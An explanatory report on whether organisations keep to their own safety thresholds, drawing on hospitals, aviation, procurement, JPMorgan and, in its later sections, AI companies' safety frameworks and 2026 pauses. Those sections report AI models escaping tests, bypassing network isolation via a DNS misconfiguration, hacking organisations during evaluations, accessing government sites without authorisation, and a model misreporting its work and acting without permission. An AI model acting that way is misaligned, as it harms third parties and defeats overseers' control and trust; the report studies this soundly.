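Hospitals have the same difficulty. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes a concern that a threshold of 5 would send doctors more alerts than they could manage. Some hospitals therefore let senior ward nurses cancel an alert, for instance if the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses can also call for help when the score is below 5. Letting nurses cancel alerts reduces the load on doctors, but it makes the review depend on the nurses' judgment, which the score was supposed to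 supplement. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, examined a cohort of 100,362 at an English hospital and concluded that the recommended responses should be re-evaluated for patients already on the wards. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* says that a score can distract staff if it only repeats what they can already see.

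The evidence on reluctance to speak up is mixed. In the pilot survey, 56 percent of those who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Yet the two groups rated their willingness to challenge a colleague almost equally, so general timidity doesn't explain the silence. Under many procedures, the pilot monitoring the instruments speaks only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that all is well, nobody noticed a problem, or someone noticed but didn't dare say so. Blajev and Curtis recommend a compulsory call at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet on every approach, so that a missing call would signal a problem. They expect automatic alerts to work even better, because these don't depend on someone being willing to contradict the captain.

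Haste is the explanation with the least support in the survey, where pilots rated commercial pressure low and company pressure even lower. The Orbic Air crash is also evidence against haste, because the pilots had time to update their form. More time would probably help staff on a busy ward, but it would do little to change how a crew responds if they think the limit is wrong.

Managers may also let noncompliance continue because they don't know about it. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 128 airline managers, and the 54 who gave a compliance rate from their company's flight data put it at 44 percent on average. Either their airlines had unusually high compliance or many of these managers were mistaken. More than a third disagreed that they debrief every crew that breaks the policy. Blajev and Curtis advise airlines to set a target for compliance and to follow up each unstable landing without punishing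 the crew. Those conversations would also help an airline learn which explanation fits its own pilots.

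## Do people adjust the score or the limit to avoid the review?

People adjust numbers to stay below a threshold, and counts of ignored thresholds miss this because no threshold appears to have been crossed. The best evidence comes from public contracting, where researchers can compare thousands of contracts on either side of a cut-off. A US Senate investigation of JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses describes how the bank responded after exceeding its limits. For flight risk scores, the only evidence is testimony.

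### Clustering below the cut-off

When people adjust scores to avoid a review, more cases than expected fall just below the cut-off and fewer fall just above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charter company reviews every flight that scores above 20. The table compares the number of flights at each score over a year with the number expected if the threshold had no effect.

| Score | Expected flights | Actual flights | Difference |
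|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 44 | 52 | +8 |
| 19 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| 20 | 36 | 68 | +32 |
| 21 | 33 | 13 | −20 |
| 22 | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| 23 | 27 | 7 | −20 |
| 24 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The company has 60 more flights than expected at scores of 18 to 20, and 60 fewer at 21 to 23. Because the two numbers match, it is more likely that crews lowered the scores of 60 flights than that the company happened to make fewer risky trips. A crew could do this by omitting a hazard worth 2 or 3 points from the form. The chief pilot therefore reviews 30 flights scoring 21 to 23 instead of 90.

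The calculation depends on the expected numbers, which researchers often estimate by drawing a smooth curve through the counts further from the cut-off. This method could give wrong estimates for flight scores, because fixed point values make some totals more common than others. Scores from before a company had a threshold are a better guide. Chamberlain's charter company had 734 such scores, which it could have compared with those on the forms it later required for randomly chosen flights.

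Even with perfect estimates, the company couldn't conclude that its crews had cheated. The same pattern would appear if crews had lowered a score from 23 to 20 by replacing an inexperienced colleague or choosing a better airport, which is what the company wants them to do. Someone would have to compare the forms with the crew records and weather reports for those flights to find out which had happened.

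### Czech public contracts

In July 2006, the Czech Republic allowed public bodies to skip open competition for contracts below a set value and instead invite bids from five or more firms of their choice. For construction, the limit was 20 million crowns, about 1 million dollars. Each public body estimated the value of its own contracts, using cost standards that nobody enforced. Firms could bid more than the estimate, so an official could set the estimate low without limiting the final price.

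Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, looked for clustering just below the cut-off in contracts from 2005 to 2010. They grouped the contracts by value in steps of 250,000 crowns and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the last 750,000 crowns below the cut-off. They used the curve to estimate how many contracts to expect in that range. The table uses the detailed results in Palguta (2016), a dissertation that contains the study, and the expected numbers are calculated from those results.

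| Type of contract | Expected in the last 750,000 crowns | Excess over that number | Increase in the last 250,000 crowns after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 186 | 581 | 156% |
| Goods | 424 | 282 | 113% |
| Services | 497 | 501 | 182% |

The excess is 1,364 contracts, or 11 percent of the 12,372 that officials awarded through the new procedure. The total depends somewhat on the method. In Palguta and Pertold's online appendix, the excess is 1,308 contracts with steps of 200,000 crowns and 1,932, or 16 percent, with steps of 500,000.

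Palguta and Pertold prefer the figures in the last column, which compare the same range of values before and after the reform. Officials like round numbers, and contracts already clustered at roughly every million crowns before the cut-off existed. Estimates based on the smooth curve count some of this clustering as evasion, an error that the before-and-after comparison removes.

The timing of the clustering is evidence against another innocent explanation, that public bodies simply needed a lot of projects of about that size. There was no statistically significant clustering in 2005. It appeared in goods and services in 2006 and in construction in 2007. The later date for construction makes sense because building contracts take longer to prepare.

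In 2010 the cluster of construction contracts was still just below the cut-off of 20 million crowns. If it had existed because officials needed a particular kind of building, rising construction costs would have pushed it above the cut-off by then. For goods and services, the cut-offs fell by about a quarter between 2006 and 2010, and the clusters moved down with them. Palguta and Pertold also found no clustering at 20 million crowns among construction contracts awarded through procedures that the cut-off didn't restrict.

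These checks are convincing evidence that officials responded to the cut-off, but they don't show how. An official who understates the cost of a bridge looks the same in the data as one who drops a footpath from the plan to make the bridge cheaper. More suspiciously, construction contracts just below the cut-off were about three times as likely after the reform as before to go to firms with untraceable owners. Prices on those contracts, as a share of the official estimate, were 8.9 percentage points higher than on contracts that went to other firms. But the study has no data on quality, so the higher prices may have paid for better work.

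### Evasion with good results

In Italy, similar evasion seems to have improved public works. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) examined contracts from 2000 to 2005 and found about 400 more than expected just below 200,000 euros and 253 more than expected just below 300,000. Officials had less freedom to choose the bidders for contracts above each value. Above 300,000 euros, they could restrict the bidding only in a disaster or other extreme conditions, and had to justify it to an outside authority. An official who valued a contract at 299,000 euros therefore avoided something close to a compulsory review.

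Coviello and colleagues estimate that the manipulation shortened projects and reduced delays and cost overruns. Bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, showed the clustering, but those run by elected officials did not. When Italy moved the cut-offs in 2006, manipulation fell and the results got worse. Coviello and colleagues infer that appointed officials were mainly getting around rules that were too strict.

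Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found the opposite in Hungary. Buyers there also manipulated contract values to avoid auctions, but their greater freedom raised prices, led them to choose less productive firms, and benefited firms connected to the governing party. Clustering is therefore good evidence that people are avoiding a rule, but someone still has to find out whether the rule was worth following.

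Officials can also get below a limit by splitting a contract, much as a nuclear plant could split a 14-day repair into two. Unlike lowering a contract's value, splitting increases the number of contracts. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, looked for splits in Colombia by matching contracts from the same buyer that had similar types, dates, values and durations. Officials mainly lowered values at the smaller of two limits and seem to have relied more on splitting at the larger one. An auditor who checks each contract separately would miss the splits.

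### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

A contract has one estimated value when an official chooses the procedure, but the risk of a bank's investments changes every day. A portfolio can therefore cross a limit after people have committed to it. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than 6 billion dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Traders in the London branch of its chief investment office had built up the positions.

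*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reports that the portfolio behind the trades breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, or about four times per trading day. Managers tolerated many of these breaches and let trading continue, just as pilots sometimes land from an unstable approach.

The bank ended other breaches by raising the limit, which left the risk unchanged. This also happens in public contracting. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for corruption investigators, gives the example of officials who raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000.

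JPMorgan also changed how it measured risk. One of its limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under fairly normal conditions. In January 2012 the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved this figure and ended a breach of the limit. If value at risk grows in proportion to position size, the traders could then have roughly doubled their positions before the figure returned to its old level. The bank found errors in the new model and went back to the previous one in May.

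A flight operator could use any of these methods. Suppose a flight scores 23, including 5 points for night operation, and the company reviews flights that score above 20.

| Method | What happens to the flight that scores 23 | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the breach | It leaves without a review | A list of high scores and the response to each |
| Raise the limit | The company changes the cut-off to 25 | The old and new limits, with dates |
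| Change the measure | The company cuts the points for night from 5 to 2, so the score is 20 | Scores for the same flights under both versions |

A regulator who sees only the number of breaches would notice the first method but could mistake the other two for an improvement. The Senate investigation can't show how common any of them is, because it examined one bank after a huge loss. Other banks may have done the same without losing money or attracting attention.

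### Flight risk scores

There doesn't seem to be a published study of clustering in flight risk scores. In NBAA's *FRATs Offer Added Level of Safety* (2022), Dan Ramirez, general manager of the operator GMJ Air Shuttle, says there are many examples of forms being "pencil-whipped", or filled in without properly assessing the flight, because crews feel pressure to make a trip happen. His account is plausible and fits with the pilots at Chamberlain's company who never ticked the line for short rest, but it is testimony and doesn't show how often this happens. Carelessness also differs from falsification, since a careless pilot could tick a hazard that isn't there.

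At Ramirez's company, dispatchers score each flight independently of the crew, and the two sides compare results before departure, with the chief pilot joining in if there are concerns. The company could use these comparisons to count how often the crew gives the lower score. Suppose the scores differ on 50 flights and the crew's is lower on 40 of them. If each side were equally likely to give the lower score, the crew's would be lower on 40 or more of the 50 flights only about once in 80,000 times.

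That wouldn't prove evasion, because crews may be optimistic about every flight or know about improvements the dispatcher missed. The company could check whether the gap is larger when the dispatcher's score is just above the cut-off. Generally optimistic crews would give lower scores whether the dispatcher's score was 12 or 22, but crews trying to avoid a review have little reason to alter a 12.

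### Legitimate changes

A lower score often means the threshold has worked, as when the chief pilot in the FAA's example replaced the first officer. If he had instead kept the first officer and deleted the 3 points for little recent flying, the score would have fallen just as far, but the flight would have been no safer. Someone outside the crew can tell which happened by checking who flew.

Measures sometimes need correcting too. Chamberlain's managers rewrote two lines of their form because pilots wouldn't answer the originals honestly. A bank can test its measure against results. If it defines value at risk as the loss that should be exceeded on 5 percent of days, it should see larger losses on about 12 days in a year of 250 trading days. If it sees only two, the measure is probably too high and the bank has a good reason to lower it. If it sees 30 under a new model, the new model's estimates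 are too low.

Flight operators and AI developers can't run this test because the accidents they want to prevent are too rare, so they have to rely more on how the change is made. A written reason helps because others can check it. A company might write that it now has better equipment for night landings, which is a claim about risk, or that the chief pilot has too many reviews, which is a claim about workload. Either could justify a change, but a company that gives the workload reason is accepting more risk to save time and should say so.

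An independent reviewer could then rescore last year's flights under the new rule. If the company reviewed 90 flights and 50 of them would no longer need review, the reviewer should check how often reviewing those 50 led to a different crew, route or departure time. If 20 flights changed, the new rule would remove some useful reviews. If none changed, the old limit was probably wasting the chief pilot's time, although the crews may have prepared more carefully because they expected a review.

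Ideally, the company makes the change before any case depends on it. JPMorgan's new model instead took effect during a breach and ended it. But people often discover that a limit is wrong only when a harmless case crosses it, so banning changes at that point would preserve bad limits. A better rule is to apply the old limit to the current case and the new one to later cases. If the old limit was too low, the company has done only one unnecessary review. The same rule would suit an AI developer that revises its framework while a model is awaiting release.

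## Have AI companies kept to their own thresholds under release pressure?

AI companies have skipped or hurried some of their own safety reviews, and several have loosened their rules. But since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped training and held back new models, at some disadvantage to themselves. Only one of those decisions, about OpenAI's Astra in August, clearly followed from a threshold the company had already published.

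### Reviews missed or hurried

| When | What happened | Who reported it | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it | A named former OpenAI employee | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| May 2024 | OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week | Unnamed employees | It cut no corners, though the launch was stressful for staff |
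| October 2024 | Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late, among other lapses | The company | The lapses posed minimal risk |
| March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report | Anyone could compare the dates | The release was experimental |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gave some testers days instead of months | Unnamed staff and outside testers | Its tests had become more efficient |
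| July 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report | Outside researchers | None in their study |
| July 2026 | OpenAI did not monitor a model that escaped from a test | The company's chief scientist | It had underestimated the model |

The India test is the best established of the early cases because Microsoft eventually admitted it. The New York Times reported it in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He had heard that Microsoft did not wait for the board that it and OpenAI had set up to approve major releases. Microsoft first replied that the test had used no OpenAI model. It later conceded that some users had received answers from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. By then the board could no longer prevent the test, so this was a missed review, much like Survival Flight's missing worksheet.

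OpenAI did carry out the review for GPT-4o, but the quality of that review is disputed. Employees told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI's framework set no minimum time for the tests, so completing them in a week did not break any written rule.

The Financial Times reported a similar complaint about several models in April 2025. Some problems come to light only when experts have time to explore. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities emerged two months into testing. A one-week review would probably have missed them. Still, a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, since a company can automate work that people used to do by hand.

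Anthropic's lapses look trivial in comparison. Besides the late tests, the company reported confusion over how to record changes to its evaluations, and some tests in which better prompting might have raised the model's scores slightly. Unusually, Anthropic published these lapses although no leak or accident had prompted it to. Ranking companies by their number of known lapses will therefore penalize those that look for their own.

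A late safety report is the easiest lapse for outsiders to spot, but it doesn't prove that the review was late too. A company may finish its tests on time and take weeks to write them up. xAI's omission is harder to excuse because the company had promised in its framework to share test results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

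### The July 2026 escape

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had until then concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every case in which a model used tools. OpenAI had judged the danger too low to require the monitoring that might have caught the attack, so this was not a case of ignoring an alarm.

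California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If OpenAI did ignore such signs, underestimating the model is a much weaker excuse.

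OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta during tests. This gives some support to OpenAI's first point but doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its own promises.

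Those promises are central to the case. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls them deceptive and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is relying on public nuisance and unfair competition law. If he wins under unfair competition law, a company might face penalties for misleading statements about safety even in documents that SB 53 doesn't cover. These are still allegations, and an incident does not necessarily mean that a threshold was breached.

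### Changes to the rules

xAI dropped a set of thresholds soon after releasing a model that exceeded some of them. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above the ones for cyber ability, and the final framework, published in August, left them out, Stelling and colleagues note. A draft is not a promise, and the final version did contain the limits on restricted answers and dishonesty. Even so, the sequence resembles JPMorgan's change of risk model during a breach, and xAI would fail the simple test of applying the old limit to the case already under review.

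In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements after a rival releases a system with weaker safeguards. The company argues that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

Stelling and colleagues object that if several companies measure risk relative to competitors, they may all lower their standards together. Suppose three companies each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and one drops to 80 percent. If the others need only stay ahead of the weakest, they can drop to 81 percent and let through 19 percent of dangerous requests instead of 5 percent. The other conditions in OpenAI's clause are meant to prevent this. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the clause so far.

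Anthropic made a larger concession to competition in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe.

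That argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't remove the danger from its rivals' models. But the exception applies in a close race, when the temptation to release too early is greatest and the pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic also has to judge whether a lead is "significant" without fully knowing what its competitors are building. The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses", which turned out to be premature.

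OpenAI had a good practical reason for the change to its *Preparedness Framework* that it announced in August 2026. Most of the document dates from 2023, and models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds its writers had imagined, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also wanted the rules to cover training more fully, because the Hugging Face attack had happened during a test, before any release.

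A critic could answer that a company should not rewrite its rules just as a model reaches the highest level in them. OpenAI can partly defend itself, because it classified Astra under the old Critical threshold instead of waiting for a new one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI also wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, continues. Such a requirement would be stricter than the old one, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what the company has relaxed in exchange until it publishes the whole framework.

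Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They recommend that companies log each change and the reason for it, which would let readers tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

### Training and releases held back

The table lists the stops that OpenAI and Anthropic made public in the second half of 2026.

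| Company and date | What stopped | Main cause | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Models in research clusters running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Incident | Job by job |
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Incident and judgment | When new security requirements were in place |
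| OpenAI, from August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Capability threshold | Job by job |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Incident | After 11 days |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgment about test results | OpenAI dropped the release |
| Anthropic, by November 30 | General release of some new models | Judgment that filters against misuse fell short | No date given |
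| Anthropic, by November 30 | Full internal use of one model | Judgment | No date given |
| Anthropic, November 30 | The start of training for its next model | Judgment | January at the earliest |

No number alone caused any of these stops. The August slowdown on Astra comes closest to how a threshold is supposed to work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

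Even here, it is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack also covered some of Astra's training, so OpenAI would have lost part of that time anyway. OpenAI estimates that the extra monitoring it introduced, which is ongoing, takes computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

Someone also had to judge when it was safe to restart after a stop. OpenAI says it restarted its large training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On September 20, IT之家 reports, a model in training got around the company's network isolation by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. It isn't clear from the public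 accounts whether this was the same run. Either way, the new requirements had left a gap that OpenAI's reviewers did not know about.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, probably until the first week or so of October. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It gave no measure of confidence, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what would have extended the pause.

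### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety concerns can stop a release despite commercial pressure. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had been aiming for an October launch, and that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision.

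Jain said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. In the statement Beaumont quotes, she said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

OpenAI has not published a preset threshold for these behaviours, or the model's scores. The "bar" may have been its previous model's performance. That would be a reasonable rule, and a company could state it in numbers if it ran enough tests. If the old model exceeded its instructions in 2 of 100 tests and the new one in 5 of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures were 20 and 50 in 1,000 tests each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the company could block the release on those numbers alone.

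The decision hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was already available and OpenAI planned to concentrate on future models that it expected to be even more capable. The timing also makes the motive harder to judge, since OpenAI had both safety and political reasons to hold back an unreliable model. It confirmed the delay a week after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

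### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic announced three separate delays on November 30, which some news reports conflated. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six-week delay applies to the release of the latest model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it applies to the next model's early training, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The pause on releases is separate and has no fixed end.

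In the passage that Johnson quotes, chief executive Dario Amodei says Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. That standard is a threshold for safeguards, like the failure rates in xAI's framework, but Anthropic did not say what it was. The company also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

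The training delay was a precaution, and Amodei said no security incident had caused it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company is using the time to move well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and says it has already fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company is again both setting the standard and judging whether it has met it.

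The policy Anthropic adopted in February does not seem to have required it to delay training in a close race. It still delayed training 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion and increased the pressure to satisfy investors. Amodei presents the delays as a way to show competitors that responsible practices are possible. The delays are a counterexample to the claim that voluntary pauses had ended, although a company can easily withdraw a voluntary delay.

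OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards, even though the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, InfoCom reports. A company that can see its own delay but not its rivals' precautions will probably underestimate how careful they are and pause for less time than it would under a shared rule.

All of these stops came after the Hugging Face attack. Safety teams may have become more cautious because models had become more dangerous, or executives may have become more willing to listen to them because journalists, regulators and customers were watching. The record doesn't show which explanation is right. A harder test would be whether companies still hold models back after a year without a public incident.

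In an earlier case, a preset alert threshold had an effect without stopping anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for one kind of cyber ability, though not the capability threshold itself, according to an evidence sheet by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Alert thresholds are meant to prompt this kind of response, which a list of cancelled releases would leave out.

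### Grades from outside researchers

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 percent for moderately good coverage, and 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and the table shows the overall score and the scores for two of these groups.

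| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The bottom row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is three times the median, so the low grades aren't due only to an unrealistic standard. The gap is widest in governance, which includes the checks most likely to matter when executives are in a hurry. Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would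 tolerate.

Small differences between the scores mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one of them from 25 to 50 percent would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such disagreements between graders could reverse Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI. Cohere, which came last with 8 percent, would still trail Anthropic even if it gained 25 points on every criterion. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

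The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. For the July 2025 edition, outside experts assigned letter grades based on 33 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) a D or D−. The institute's evidence sheet lists no published safety framework for any of the three Chinese companies. SaferAI's study graded only companies that had a framework. It names six others, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one and had not.

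The two assessments disagree about Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its framework describes threats and monitoring after release more explicitly. The Future of Life Institute ranks Google clearly higher, as does AI Lab Watch, another rating project, which gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues score the written frameworks, while the other two projects also consider evidence such as safety research and reports on particular models, so a company's behavior can affect its grade from them even if its framework stays the same.

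Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit of grading documents, which is that a company may do more or less than it promises. Their method gives credit for defining a threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model, and for outside audits even if the auditors lack the expertise to find anything. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, and OpenAI's 33 percent is for the framework it is rewriting.

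### Unknown models, scores and decisions

Nobody outside the companies has a complete list of their models, with each model's scores and the decisions that followed, so even a run of well-publicized delays is hard to interpret. The same five announcements could come from a company that held back five of the six models that crossed a threshold, and so took its rules seriously, or from one that held back five of 50 and usually ignored them.

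Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, KTVU reports. If each intrusion came from a single run, which the report doesn't specify, about one run in 47,000 led to an intrusion. Bonta gives no such total for his 80 incidents, and he says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency". To measure compliance with thresholds, a company would have to publish how many models it tested, how many reached a threshold, and how many went ahead without the required safeguards or approval.

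Disclosure often depends on someone asking. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired. The newspaper was also the first to report that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reporters may never hear about a model that a company abandons earlier in development, or approves for its own employees despite an adviser's objection.

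## Does a compulsory review prevent harm, and do hard stops work better than warnings?

Showing that reviews prevent harm requires a comparison with similar cases that nobody reviewed, so even a complete list of AI companies' decisions wouldn't be enough. Hospitals have made such comparisons in randomized trials. The largest found no clear benefit from a numeric trigger for review, but staff often failed to call the reviewers. Another trial tested a hard stop that blocked a risky prescription until the doctor took further steps. The hard stop changed far more orders than a phone call did, but some patients got their drugs late.

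### The MERIT trial

A medical emergency team is a group of doctors and nurses who come to an ordinary ward when a patient is getting worse, ideally before the patient's heart stops. Staff call the team when the patient's breathing rate, pulse or blood pressure crosses a set value, when the patient becomes less alert, or when they are worried about the patient for any other reason.

The MERIT trial randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to carry on as before. Staff at the 12 hospitals had four months of preparation, with lectures, videos and a list of the criteria on every ID badge. The table shows the results reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) for the next six months.

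| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with teams | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Main outcome: cardiac arrest, unexpected death or unplanned intensive care | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.19 | 4.68 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the main outcome was only 9 percent lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

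One reason may be that the teams never saw most of the patients they were meant to help. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30 percent. The effect of a review on a whole hospital is roughly

overall reduction = share of endangered patients reviewed × share of harm a review prevents

If teams saw 30 percent of endangered patients and prevented 30 percent of the harm among them, the overall reduction would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, about what the trial found. But the trial was too small to tell whether the reviews had this effect or none. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, explain that the researchers had planned to detect a 30 percent reduction. This would have taken over 100 hospitals, because bad outcomes were rarer than expected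 and hospitals differed more. If teams saw only 30 percent of endangered patients, they would also have had to prevent all of the harm among them to achieve that reduction. The true share may have been higher, because the 30 percent figure leaves out patients whom a team kept out of intensive care.

*Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, gives a different interpretation of the MERIT result. The criteria missed more than half of the patients who urgently went to intensive care. Of those who had met the criteria, staff referred about 90 percent to intensive care doctors in both groups of hospitals, whether or not they called the new team. If this is right, MERIT mostly compared a formal review with an informal one.

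The main outcome is also an awkward measure because it counts an unplanned admission to intensive care as a failure, even though a good review often leads to one. A team could therefore save lives without improving the main outcome.

Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the MERIT data in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*. For every 10 percent increase in the share of calls that were early, meaning not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, there were 2 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and about 1 fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. But the link may be partly arithmetic, because a fall in calls for arrests or deaths raises the early share even if staff make no more early calls. If a hospital has 60 early calls and 40 calls for arrests or deaths, 60 percent are early. If the 40 fall to 20 for some unrelated reason, the early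 share rises to 75 percent (60 of 80).

### Later reviews of emergency teams

Later reviews of the evidence disagree, mainly because they include different kinds of study. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) combined 29 studies and found that adult deaths in hospital were 13 percent lower with rapid response teams. Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team. In the few adult studies with stronger designs, deaths were 9 percent lower.

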